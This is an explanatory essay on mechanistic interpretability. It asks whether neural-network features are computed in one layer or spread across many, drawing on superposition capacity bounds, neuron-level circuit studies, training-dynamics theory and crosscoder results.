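*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved a limit on how far this compression can go by counting the tasks a network might have to perform. Suppose we want a network that can compute any 1,000 of the 499,500 ANDs, in any order, and we may change only its weights. There are about $499{,}500^{1000}$ such tasks. Each needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least $1000 \times \log_2 499{,}500 \approx 18{,}930$ bits. A square matrix for $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, so at eight bits per weight the network needs at least 49 neurons.

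In general, computing $m'$ features of this kind takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Adler and Shavit give a construction that uses on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, which is close to this minimum. The lower bound means that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. This limit holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below half. The limit for representing features is far higher, since the number of features that $n$ neurons can represent can grow exponentially with $n$.

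The construction, too, relies on sparsity, since it assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing $v$ active inputs increases the network size it requires by a factor that includes $v2^v$, which is 8 for two inputs and 10,240 for ten.

Adler and Shavit explain that their limit covers a different problem from universal AND, which Hänni and colleagues compute with so few neurons that it seems to break the limit. In the version of universal AND that needs the fewest neurons, every input arrives separately and every AND has its own output. The neuron count leaves out the many weights needed to read out 499,500 ANDs. Adler and Shavit instead require the layer to receive and deliver its features in compressed form, as a layer in the middle of a network would have to.

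It is harder to say whether a real model needs more features than one layer can compute. Each MLP layer in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which makes $n^2/\log n$ about 21 million. The true limit could be several times higher or lower, because the bound leaves out a constant factor. Adler and Shavit suppose that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features. They extrapolate from a sparse autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 12 million interpretable features and which its makers thought was orders of magnitude too small. If Adler and Shavit are right, one layer is probably too small, but this compares a rough bound with an extrapolation from sparse autoencoders, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

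Counting the features researchers can read may also overstate how many the model needs. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, although the network uses none of them. They suggest this could explain why Marks found so many readable XORs in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks's control with shuffled weights counts against that explanation, but the model may still never use some readable features.

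The bound does imply that capacity depends on the number of weights. Ten layers have ten times as many weights as one, so a model that needs all its capacity has to use all its layers.

### Spreading one computation over ten layers

If ten layers of 1,000 neurons don't use one another's outputs, they behave like one layer of 10,000 neurons. Similarly, two of Lindsey and colleagues' parallel branches behave like one wider layer.

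The universal AND example can therefore be spread over ten layers by assigning each of its 10,000 neurons to one of them at random. One part of the residual stream holds the inputs and another holds the ANDs, and every layer reads only from the first part and writes only to the second. After the tenth layer, the stream holds the same sums that a single large layer would have written, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The 100 neurons that compute A AND B are spread across the layers, about ten in each, so each layer writes about a tenth of the feature. This is cross-layer superposition, and for each feature it is also parallel splitting.

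It works because the inputs and outputs lie in separate parts of the stream. If their directions overlapped, layer 2 would read the unfinished ANDs from layer 1 as inputs, and each later layer would add to the errors. Real models have far fewer dimensions than features, so they could only approximately separate the two. Some leakage would be harmless if it stayed well below the level at which neurons respond.

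Partway through such a computation, the features are unreliable as well as weak. With A, B and C active, the average reading after the first layer is 0.11 for A AND B and 0.02 for A AND D. A cut-off of 0.05 separates these averages, but each reading rests on only about ten neurons, so individual readings vary much more by chance than they do after the tenth layer. Of the 2,991 pairs with exactly one member present, about 50 would read above 0.05, even though only three pairs are present. After the tenth layer, hardly any false pair would read above 0.5. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream after layer 1 would therefore receive a mixture of true and false ANDs, and many of its dictionary entries might not correspond to anything the finished computation uses.

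### What it takes to split a single feature

The same ten layers could also divide the work by feature, with each AND computed entirely in one layer. If the 1,000 inputs are split into four groups of 250, four of the layers can each compute the ANDs within one group (31,125 pairs each), and the other six can each compute the ANDs between a different pair of groups (62,500 pairs each). Together, the ten layers cover all 499,500 pairs.

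Capacity can explain why a network uses all its layers, but not whether a particular feature is computed in one layer or built up gradually across several. A feature can build up gradually only if at least two neurons each compute part of it or a noisy version of it, because once one neuron computes it exactly, other layers have nothing to add.

Pooling noisy neurons across layers can help. In the four-group arrangement, if neurons still read each relevant input with probability 0.1, each AND has about ten neurons, all in one layer, compared with a hundred in the scattered version. An average over ten has about three times the random error of an average over a hundred. Raising the probability to 0.32 would bring the number back to a hundred, but each additional active input that the layer reads would then add 0.32 to a false reading instead of 0.1. A network that needs accurate values for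 all the ANDs at once would do better to scatter each AND's neurons across layers.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks use several neurons per feature in this way. In the part of Adler and Shavit's construction that handles inputs used in only a few ANDs, both inputs to each AND feed a random set of neurons assigned to that AND. The sets overlap, which makes each neuron noisy, and a second step averages out the noise. Adler and Shavit report that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found the same arrangement in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Those are toy networks, and the finding concerns neurons in the same layer, so it supports the idea that networks pool neurons to compute a feature, but not that they spread the computation across layers.

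Splitting features across layers also limits how many can be computed in sequence. A feature's inputs must be ready before the first layer that contributes to it, and nothing can rely on the finished feature until the last contributing layer has written its share. This is why it matters that most features need few steps. A 32-layer model that spreads every feature over ten layers can compute only three features in a chain, each from the one before. If a calculation in the same model needs thirty successive steps, almost every step has to be completed within one layer.

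Even where splitting a feature across layers is possible and useful, it only happens if training produces it. If one layer has space for all of a feature's hundred neurons, counting neurons and weights doesn't explain why a network would spread them across ten layers. The reason would have to come from training, perhaps from weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

### Features that need depth

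Some features are hard to compute in one layer, however wide, because they take several steps. Hänni and colleagues show how to compress several logical steps into one layer. If each neuron subtracts $n-1$ instead of 1, the same random wiring computes ANDs of $n$ inputs at a time. A circuit of $L$ steps, in which each gate combines two values, can always be written as a weighted sum of ANDs, as XOR was earlier, but each AND can involve up to $2^L$ inputs. That is up to eight inputs for three steps and up to 1,024 for ten. The width their method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it compresses.

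Matus Telgarsky proved that for some functions no method avoids this cost. The standard example starts with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Two neurons are enough to compute the tent map $t$, whose graph has one peak. If the next layer applies $t$ to the result, the graph has two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. After twenty layers, which use 40 neurons in total, the graph is a sawtooth with 524,288 peaks. A single layer adds up ReLUs of $x$, and each ReLU adds only one bend to the graph. The sawtooth has 1,048,575 bends, so one layer would need more than a million neurons to compute it exactly. Telgarsky's theorem shows that a small single layer can't approximate it closely either.

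The theorem shows that depth can save an enormous number of neurons, but not how much depth a language model needs, since few features of text are likely to resemble a sawtooth with half a million peaks. The twenty layers are an example of sequential composition because layer 19 outputs a different function, with half as many peaks, and only layer 20 outputs the final sawtooth.

### If most neurons have one job

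Pooling many noisy neurons makes most sense if the network has more features than neurons. In that case, some neurons must serve more than one feature, as Chan's *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) points out. If nearly every neuron were dedicated to a single feature, there would be less need for computation in superposition. And if a single neuron computes a feature, that happens in a single layer, because each neuron belongs to only one layer.

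If each neuron computed only one feature, the model would still need all its layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, so no layer could compute more than 14,336 features. This part of the capacity argument therefore holds without superposition, but it then implies that each feature appears in one step.

Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning has drawn attention partly because the earlier figures were so low. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Chan, only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the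 same model have one main meaning. The two percentages measure different things, because an explanation can correctly identify a neuron's main meaning and still predict its activation badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, warns against treating the new results as a like-for-like improvement.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from neurons whose inputs looked unrelated until someone found what they had in common. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, which researchers had long cited as an example of arbitrary mixing, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it detects V-shaped contours, including those of flames. A neuron in a language model responded to the letters "pr", to some Bengali text and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings turned out to be encoded words containing "pr". In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates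 that about 7 per cent of neurons, counted as before, have two related functions and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

Neel Nanda, who had already objected that this defines a single meaning too loosely, thinks several of the examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might contribute to something quite different when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This second objection matters more for the question of layers, because a feature that depends on a combination of neurons can extend over several layers even if each neuron has a clear main function. In the universal AND example, however, each neuron reads about a hundred unrelated inputs. Cammarata's results make such extreme mixing look less likely in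 large models, even by Nanda's stricter standard.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent" and compared its scores for "are" and "is". They left about 200 MLP neurons alone (counting a neuron separately at each token) and fixed all the others at their average activations. The model's preference for the correct verb was almost unchanged. When they instead fixed the 200 and left the rest alone, the preference nearly disappeared. Earlier work had concluded that neurons were a poor unit for such analysis, partly because it examined the entries of each MLP's output vector, which gave circuits about a hundred times larger.

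A circuit of 200 neurons is small for a model with hundreds of thousands of them, but we can't tell from its size what each neuron does. Some may detect the subject, others may carry its grammatical number past a distracting phrase, and others may favour a verb form. Alternatively, dozens of them may write the same feature.

Arora and colleagues also examined questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. On the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and sorted 23 of the most interpretable ones into six groups by hand. One neuron in layer 23 responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the 50 such questions they tested, changing the strength of this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This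 makes it a good candidate for a neuron that represents a feature on its own, if the model has any.

But the group that contains this neuron, which the researchers labelled "say a capital", also has neurons in layers 17 and 21 and a second one in layer 23. The "capital" group has neurons in layers 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 and 20, and the "state" group has them in layers 0, 2, 4, 19 and 21. Many layers could be building these features together, or the spread could result from the sorting, which relied on automatically generated descriptions of the neurons. One neuron in the "capital" group mainly concerns Washington, D.C., and one in the "state" group concerns statehood, so the groups probably combine several related features, any of which might have only one neuron. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require measuring how much each neuron writes along the same direction.

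## Does training favour spreading the work or concentrating it?

Training may spread a feature over several layers even if one layer has the capacity to build it. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the prediction error. It could produce spread-out features because they incur a smaller penalty when training penalizes large weights, or because its steps happen to reach one when several arrangements would work equally well.

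### The price of a neuron

In its textbook form, weight decay adds a penalty to the error that training minimises, equal to a small constant times half the sum of the squared weights. If two networks produce identical outputs, the one with the smaller sum of squared weights therefore has the lower total. The penalties below are derived for idealised units that compute the feature exactly, not measured in real models.

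A ReLU neuron has a list of input weights of length $a$ and an output vector of length $b$, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Doubling $a$ (and the neuron's constant) while halving $b$ doesn't change what the neuron writes, so only the product $c = ab$, the neuron's strength, matters for the output. Since $(a-b)^2$ can't be negative, $a^2 + b^2$ is at least $2ab$, and so

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2} \ge ab = c$$

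A neuron of strength $c$ has the smallest penalty, $c$, when $a = b = \sqrt{c}$. If $K$ neurons each have strength $c/K$, their smallest total penalty is $K \times c/K = c$. This total is the same whether the neurons lie in one layer or in ten, so the penalty does not favour single-layer construction over parallel splitting.

Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the stream and multiply them. Three lengths now determine the strength, $c = agb$, and the cheapest unit has all three equal:

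$$\frac{a^2+g^2+b^2}{2} \ge \frac{3}{2}\,c^{2/3}$$

A unit of strength 8 has three lengths of 2 and a penalty of 6. Eight units of strength 1 have a penalty of 1.5 each, or 12 together. The penalty now favours a single unit, and therefore a single layer. The formula is exact if the gate is linear (which makes the unit bilinear) or a ReLU, and approximate for the smooth gate in Llama.

Both calculations assume that the neuron's input weights are used only for this feature. In superposition, a neuron may already respond to the feature's inputs because it is also used for other features. It then needs only new output weights to write this one. If the new direction is at right angles to the neuron's existing output vector, writing a length $x$ along it adds $x^2/2$ to the weight penalty.

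| What the network must pay for | One unit of strength 8 | Eight units of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 32 | 4 |
| Input and output weights (ReLU neuron) | 8 | 8 |
| Two sets of input weights and output weights (gated neuron) | 6 | 12 |

If neurons that already respond to a feature's inputs are scattered over several layers, the weight decay penalty is smallest when the network uses all of them to write the feature. This may be the best argument from weight decay for cross-layer superposition, but it depends on how many such neurons there are.

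### The price of a chain

Suppose a plain chain of $L$ linear layers, with no residual stream, must multiply a signal by a total gain $s$. The cheapest chain gives every layer a gain of $s^{1/L}$, and the cost is

$$\frac{L}{2}\,s^{2/L}$$

For a gain of 16, the penalty is 128 with one layer, 16 with two and 8 with four. It falls to about 7.6 with six layers but rises back to 8 with eight, because in a plain chain even a layer that leaves the signal unchanged adds 0.5.

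In a residual stream, a layer that adds nothing incurs no penalty, which changes the calculation. Suppose a feature must reach strength 16 after four layers, starting from an input of 1, and a ReLU neuron of strength $c$ multiplies what it reads by $c$ and incurs a penalty of $c$. A single neuron incurs a penalty of 16, and so do four neurons that split the work in parallel. But layer 1 can instead write 2, and each later layer can read the feature and add the same amount again. The feature's strength after each layer is then 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the total penalty is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, the lowest possible for a scheme of this kind.

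Amplifying a feature has this advantage over writing it directly only if the feature's final strength is above 1. In a real transformer, normalisation also weakens the signal that an amplifier receives once the residual stream has grown, so it's hard to say which features, if any, are strong enough for amplification to have an advantage.

### Why AdamW changes the prices

Most language models train with AdamW, whose weight decay works differently. Its parent method, Adam, divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. If the penalty were part of the error, Adam would rescale its gradient too. AdamW instead shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, separately from the rescaled gradient:

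$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\text{average gradient}}{\text{typical gradient size}} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. This rule doesn't minimise the error plus a sum of squares, so the penalties above are only a guide to its effect.

A rough calculation suggests that AdamW leans more towards spreading. If two ReLU neurons compute the same feature, one strongly and one weakly, the gradient on each neuron's input weight is proportional to its output weight. AdamW divides this gradient by its typical size, which is also proportional to the output weight, so the output weight cancels. Both neurons therefore receive the same push, $r$, and their weights settle at $r/\lambda$, where the push balances the decay. They end up equally strong, however unequal they were at the start. The same cancellation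 happens in gated neurons, for which textbook weight decay favours concentration. But the calculation assumes that each neuron serves only this feature. Gradients from other features would change the push.

### Balanced layers

Even without weight decay, gradient descent tends to keep some weights equal in size. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In a network of ReLU neurons, the gradient on a neuron's input length $a$ is $b$ times some number, and the gradient on its output length $b$ is $a$ times the same number. Therefore $a^2$ and $b^2$ always change at the same rate, and

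$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2 - b^2\right) = 0$$

If both start small, their difference stays small, so the neuron ends up close to the form with the lowest penalty, $a = b$. In a plain chain, one neuron's output weights are the next layer's input weights, so the result extends from layer to layer. Du and colleagues proved that the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring weight matrices also stays constant. Our linear chain with a total gain of 16 over four layers would therefore end up with a gain of about 2 in each layer, even without a penalty.

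This balance doesn't extend to separate transformer layers, so it can't explain why two of them would share a feature equally. It depends on being able to make one set of weights larger and the next smaller without changing the output. We can do this with a neuron's input and output weights within one MLP layer, but making layer 8 write more and layer 9 write less changes the residual stream between them.

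### When one pathway takes the whole feature

Parallel splitting resembles a network with several separate pathways whose outputs add up. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) analysed linear networks of this kind in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. They treat a feature as an independent pattern linking inputs to outputs, such as a set of properties that several objects share. Each pathway can learn part of the pattern, and training stops once the parts add up to the whole.

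In the simplest version, all $D$ weights in a pathway have the same value $w$, and the pathway contributes $w^D$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = G\,w^{D-1}$$

where $G$ is the error that remains, which is the same for every pathway. If $D$ is 2, all pathways grow at the same percentage rate, so their shares never change. If $D$ is 3 or more, a pathway with larger weights also grows at a faster percentage rate, and it uses up the error before the others can catch up.

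Suppose every weight starts at 0.10 in one pathway and 0.11 in another, and the two pathways must together contribute 1. With two weights per pathway, the second pathway starts with 55 per cent of the total contribution and keeps that share. With three weights per pathway, its share rises from 57 to 87 per cent, and with seven, it rises from 66 to more than 99.99 per cent.

Simulations by Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice are consistent with this. They trained two-pathway networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer to match eight objects with 15 properties. With two weight matrices per pathway, the features divided roughly evenly between the pathways. With seven, each of the strongest features lay almost entirely in one pathway, and the random starting weights determined which. Networks with ReLU or tanh non-linearities showed the same trend. In theory, infinitely wide pathways would share every feature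 equally, because the random differences between them would vanish.

The image network AlexNet may be a real example. Its designers divided it between two graphics processors, and one half learned mainly about colour while the other learned mainly about texture. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), a temporary deficit in one pathway early in training led the other to learn more of the feature, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

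In a transformer, an ordinary MLP neuron has two sets of weights on the path from reading the residual stream to writing back to it, and a gated neuron has three. If each layer acts as a separate pathway, ordinary neurons in different layers could share a feature indefinitely as training continues, while one gated neuron would tend to take over the feature from the others. The comparison is loose because real layers also read one another's output.

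The takeover also depends on small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that large steps can reverse it. The reason is sharpness, or how steeply the error curves around a solution. If the curvature is $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the solution by $1 - \eta\lambda$. When $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots and lands further from the solution, so training can't settle there.

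Kim and Lee proved that sharing the work equally among $H$ pathways with $D$ layers each multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/D-1}$ compared with using a single pathway. For three layers and a total strength of 8, the sharpness is 48 with one pathway and 24 with eight. This example matches the gated units in the table, where splitting doubled the weight penalty. In general, splitting raises the penalty by exactly the factor by which it lowers the sharpness. With two layers per pathway, splitting changes neither the penalty nor the sharpness.

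In this example, a step size below about 0.042 allows the one-pathway solution. Between 0.042 and 0.083, training can settle only on solutions where the pathways share at least some of the work. In simulations with two pathways of 20 layers each, one pathway took over at first, as the small-step theory predicts. Once the solution became too sharp, the error began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved part of the feature to the other pathway. A small tanh network with three layers per pathway behaved the same way.

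Kim and Lee also tested pathways of different depths. With small steps, the shallower pathway learns faster and ends up representing the feature. With large steps, part of the feature moves back to the deeper pathway. This may matter when a network could compute a feature either in one layer or through a chain of simpler features. The single layer would learn faster at first, but part of the feature could later move to the chain. However, the proofs cover only linear networks with specially aligned weights, which are very different from language models trained with AdamW.

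### Noise, friction and the choice between early and late layers

Large steps also shift work between layers in ordinary deep networks. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) compares a network to a row of springs joined by blocks, with one end fixed and a force pulling on the other. Each spring represents a layer, and its extension represents how much that layer improves the separation between classes of input. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić measured separation by comparing how much activations vary within a class with how far apart the class averages are.

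Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. Friction between the blocks and the floor stands for non-linearity. It absorbs some of the pull at each block, so the springs furthest from the pull, which represent the early layers, stretch least. Noise in training acts like shaking, which helps the blocks move. If $\mu_\rightarrow$ is the friction against moving towards the pull, $\mu_\leftarrow$ the friction against moving back and $k$ the stiffness of the springs, each spring is longer than the one before it by

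$$\frac{\mu_\rightarrow}{k} \text{ without noise}, \qquad \frac{\mu_\rightarrow - \mu_\leftarrow}{2k} \text{ with strong noise}$$

Without noise, four springs with a total extension of 16 and $\mu_\rightarrow/k = 1$ stretch by 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. If $\mu_\leftarrow/k$ is 1.5, strong noise changes this to about 4.4, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.6, so the early layers do slightly more work than the late ones. At some noise level in between, all four springs stretch equally.

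Real networks showed the same pattern. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied the activation function from a straight line to a full ReLU. They added noise in several ways, including wrong labels, dropout, smaller batches of examples and higher learning rates. With strong non-linearity and little noise, the late layers contributed most. More noise made the contributions more even, and still more made the early layers contribute most. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed equally. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, adding noise also made the contributions more even and improved accuracy.

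The model is an analogy, but it predicts the effects of several training settings with very few assumptions. However, class separation depends on many features at once. If each of ten layers fully builds a different set of features, separation can improve by the same amount in every layer even though no single feature builds up gradually.

### How much one layer can add

Designers of very deep networks often shrink each layer's write so that the stream doesn't grow too large. In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025), a network has $L$ layers of $M$ units each, and every unit's output $\phi$ counts for only $1/(LM)$ of its full size:

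$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi(h_{l-1}, z_{j,l})$$

Here $z_{j,l}$ is the weights of unit $j$ in layer $l$. One layer can then add only about $1/L$ of what the whole network adds, unless its weights grow unusually large. Chizat proved that, as such a network gets deeper, its stream approaches a smooth curve from input to output. In that limit no layer profile can have a step, so no single layer can build a feature.

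The proof also shows how closely a finite network follows the curve. The error is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}$$

The first term comes from dividing a smooth curve into $L$ steps, and the second from the random starting weights. The second term depends only on the total number of units, $LM$, so noise averages out over layers just as it does over neurons in one layer. In a small experiment with tanh units, the fitted error was $0.15/L + 0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. For 100 units, this formula gives an error of about 0.037 with ten layers of ten units and 0.024 with a hundred layers of one.

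The theorem holds for a fixed number of training steps from a random start, and the constants can grow as training continues. A long enough run could therefore give one layer weights large enough to write a whole feature. A smooth curve can also be steep. In a 32-layer model, a feature that rises over a thirtieth of the depth would look like a jump at a single layer.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of scaling in language models in *Don't be lazy*. They multiplied each layer's write by $L^{-\alpha}$ and compared $\alpha = 0.5$ with $\alpha = 1$. In a 64-layer model, these multiply each write by 1/8 and 1/64. If writes of ordinary size all point the same way, eight layers can bring a feature to strength 1 with $\alpha = 0.5$, but it takes all 64 with $\alpha = 1$. To do it alone with $\alpha = 1$, a layer would have to write 64 times as strongly as usual. Learning to do so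 could take a long time under Adam, because a larger gradient doesn't produce larger steps.

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ lets each layer add more, but it hinders feature learning by making deep networks "lazy". Each layer's weights move so little from their random starting values that the layer responds almost linearly to the changes. In a simple layer with two multiplied weights, a training step changes the output by a linear part of order $1/L$ and a non-linear part of order $L^{\alpha-2}$. As the depth $L$ grows, the two parts shrink at the same rate with $\alpha = 1$, but the non-linear part shrinks faster with $\alpha = 0.5$. At 64 layers, its size relative to the linear part is about an eighth of what it is in a very shallow network.

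Dey and colleagues call the version with $\alpha = 1$ CompleteP. The best learning rate stayed nearly constant from 2 to 128 layers with this version. Compared with a standard method that doesn't adjust for depth, it saved 12 per cent of the computation in a 1.9-billion-parameter model with the best ratio of width to depth and 34 per cent in one of the same size with 179 layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also supports this scaling for transformers, because each of their layers applies several transformations before writing to the stream. So the rule that leaves each layer the smallest share works best in very deep models. That makes gradual building more plausible, but neither study tracked individual features. In models without a depth factor, the architecture doesn't limit one layer's share in this way.

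When each layer writes little enough to the stream, the division into layers becomes partly arbitrary. Zhou and Bordelon (*Sliding Networks*, 2026) merged neighbouring layers into one wider layer, so that neurons that had read the stream one after another now read it at the same point. They also split wide layers into thin ones. In their theory, a large network behaves almost the same either way, as long as the total number of hidden neurons stays in proportion to the width of the stream. Merging two thin layers that share a feature would then make it a single-layer feature while hardly changing its neurons.

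As a network gets deeper and each layer's write to the residual stream gets smaller, random differences between layers average out, along with some of the variety in what the layers learn. Zhou and Bordelon avoid this by widening the stream in step with the total number of hidden neurons. In the GPT-2 models they trained, the layers' writes together moved the stream further than unrelated writes of the same sizes would have, so the writes pointed partly in the same directions.

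Depth doesn't always help. Zhou and Bordelon trained networks with the same number of parameters on a small Shakespeare text, and got the lowest training error by merging everything into one wide block. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes earlier work on image networks where wide, shallow designs outperformed very deep, thin ones. The proposed explanation was that extra layers add little at extreme depth.

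### Costs and benefits while the network runs

A feature built up over several layers starts to interfere with other features in the residual stream before it is finished. Suppose ten layers each write a tenth of it. Its strength is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.2 after the second, and so on up to 0.9 after the ninth. When many unrelated features add up, the interference from each grows with the square of its strength, and these nine squares sum to 2.85. The unfinished feature therefore causes about as much interference as a finished one that stays in the stream for three extra layers.

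How much this matters depends on how many half-built features are active at once. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 0.03, so 100 half-built features would disturb the reading of any other feature by about 0.16, compared with a full signal of 1. A few would do little harm, but thousands could obscure a weak signal.

Parallel splitting also requires the feature's inputs to stay in the stream until the last contributing layer has read them. Amplification doesn't require this, but it also strengthens false readings from the first layer unless the amplifiers have a threshold that removes them.

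When a feature is built up over several layers, a layer that uses it must either read a partial signal or come after the feature is complete. A neuron that reads the feature at half strength must amplify it twice as much to write the same amount, which doubles both the neuron's penalty under standard weight decay and the interference it picks up. Placing the layer later avoids this but leaves fewer layers for further computation.

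The main benefit of spreading the work is that the errors of noisy neurons average out. As in Chizat's formula, this depends on the number of neurons, not on which layers they are in. Using different layers might still help, because neurons in the same layer read the same stream, including the same interference, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The other features in the stream change between layers, so neurons further apart should make somewhat more independent errors.

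Spreading the work also protects against the loss of a layer. *On residual network depth* describes the view that a residual network is a collection of many shallower ones, since a signal can pass through each layer or skip it. Removing one layer blocks only half of the possible routes. Suppose that each layer independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If a single layer writes a feature at strength 1, the average squared error is 0.1. If ten layers share the feature equally, the error is 0.019, about a fifth as much.

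Training rewards protection against the loss of a layer only if layers, or large parts of them, fail while the network learns. Some training methods switch off whole layers at random, and dropout switches off random units within layers. Without such methods, a feature that would survive the loss of a layer reduces the training error no more than one that wouldn't.

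## What do feature dictionaries trained across layers show?

A dictionary trained on several layers at once gives layer profiles for thousands of features that nobody chose in advance. Many of these profiles rise and fall gradually, which could mean that several layers build each feature together. But the growth of the residual stream, averaging over tokens, or the dictionary's own training could also produce this pattern.

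### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder reads one token's activations at every layer and gives each dictionary entry a single activation for the whole network. If $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, the list of entry activations is

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W^l_{\text{enc}}$ sets what the crosscoder reads from layer $l$. The decoder then reconstructs every layer from the same list:

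$$\hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

Entry $i$ has a separate decoder vector $d_i^l$ for each layer, so its direction may change from layer to layer. The vector's length shows how much the entry adds to that layer's reconstruction, and the lengths plotted against layer number give a layer profile. Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat{a}^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert$$

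where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps activations sparse. The penalty adds up an entry's decoder lengths over the layers. An entry of length 1 at nine layers therefore costs 9, as much as nine entries that each serve one layer. If the penalty used the length of all nine vectors joined end to end, the cost would be only 3, and training would favour entries that span many layers.

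Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on an 18-layer model. It did better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of entries, because it didn't need a new copy of a feature for every layer, but it needed about twice the computation to reach the same result. Most entries were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. The strength sometimes dropped suddenly but often faded gradually, and many entries had substantial decoder lengths at most or all of the layers.

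The drift in direction described earlier differed between entries. One entry's direction changed about as quickly as its strength faded, another's stayed fairly stable, and a third's changed rapidly while the entry persisted through the whole model.

Lindsey and colleagues also restricted each entry to a window of neighbouring layers. Performance improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so features don't seem to span a typical number of layers. If most features extended over about three layers, for example, most of the improvement should have come from widening the window from one layer to three.

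### Other explanations for a gradual profile

Lindsey and colleagues considered the gradual profiles consistent with cross-layer superposition, but cautioned that the same profiles could arise if one layer produced the whole feature and the next amplified it. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), likewise distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly.

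The fading after the peak may come from rescaling rather than from a change to the feature. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that every layer would count about equally. The residual stream's norm usually grows from layer to layer. If a layer writes a feature at strength 1 and the norm then doubles while the feature stays the same, the feature's rescaled strength falls to 0.5.

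The rise before the peak can be misleading for a different reason. The encoder reads all 18 layers, so an entry can be active because of a feature in layer 18, while its decoder vector at layer 5 represents whatever usually accompanies that feature there. In the Michael Jordan example, the stream contains both names after layer 2, but no neuron has yet combined them. A crosscoder entry for the basketball player could have a decoder vector at layer 2 pointing along the two names, because this would reconstruct layer 2 without separate entries for them. The entry's profile would then start at layer 2, one layer before the network built the feature. Its direction would also change between layers 2 and 3, which would look like drift.

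### Before and after one MLP

A crosscoder can also compare the two sides of a single MLP. Lindsey and colleagues trained one whose encoder read only the stream just before the MLP, while its decoder reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. They compared the lengths of each entry's two decoder vectors and found three clear groups: entries that appeared only in the stream before the MLP, only in the MLP's output, or in both.

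Single-layer construction predicts the entries that appeared only in the output, since the stream didn't contain those features until this MLP wrote them. One of these entries responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind in specific contexts. The MLP seems to have combined many specific cases into a general one, much as a logical OR would.

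However, the network could also keep building these features in later layers. If layers 8 to 17 each write a tenth of a feature, it will look new at layer 8 and shared at each of the next nine layers. Ruling this out would require following the same feature through the later MLPs.

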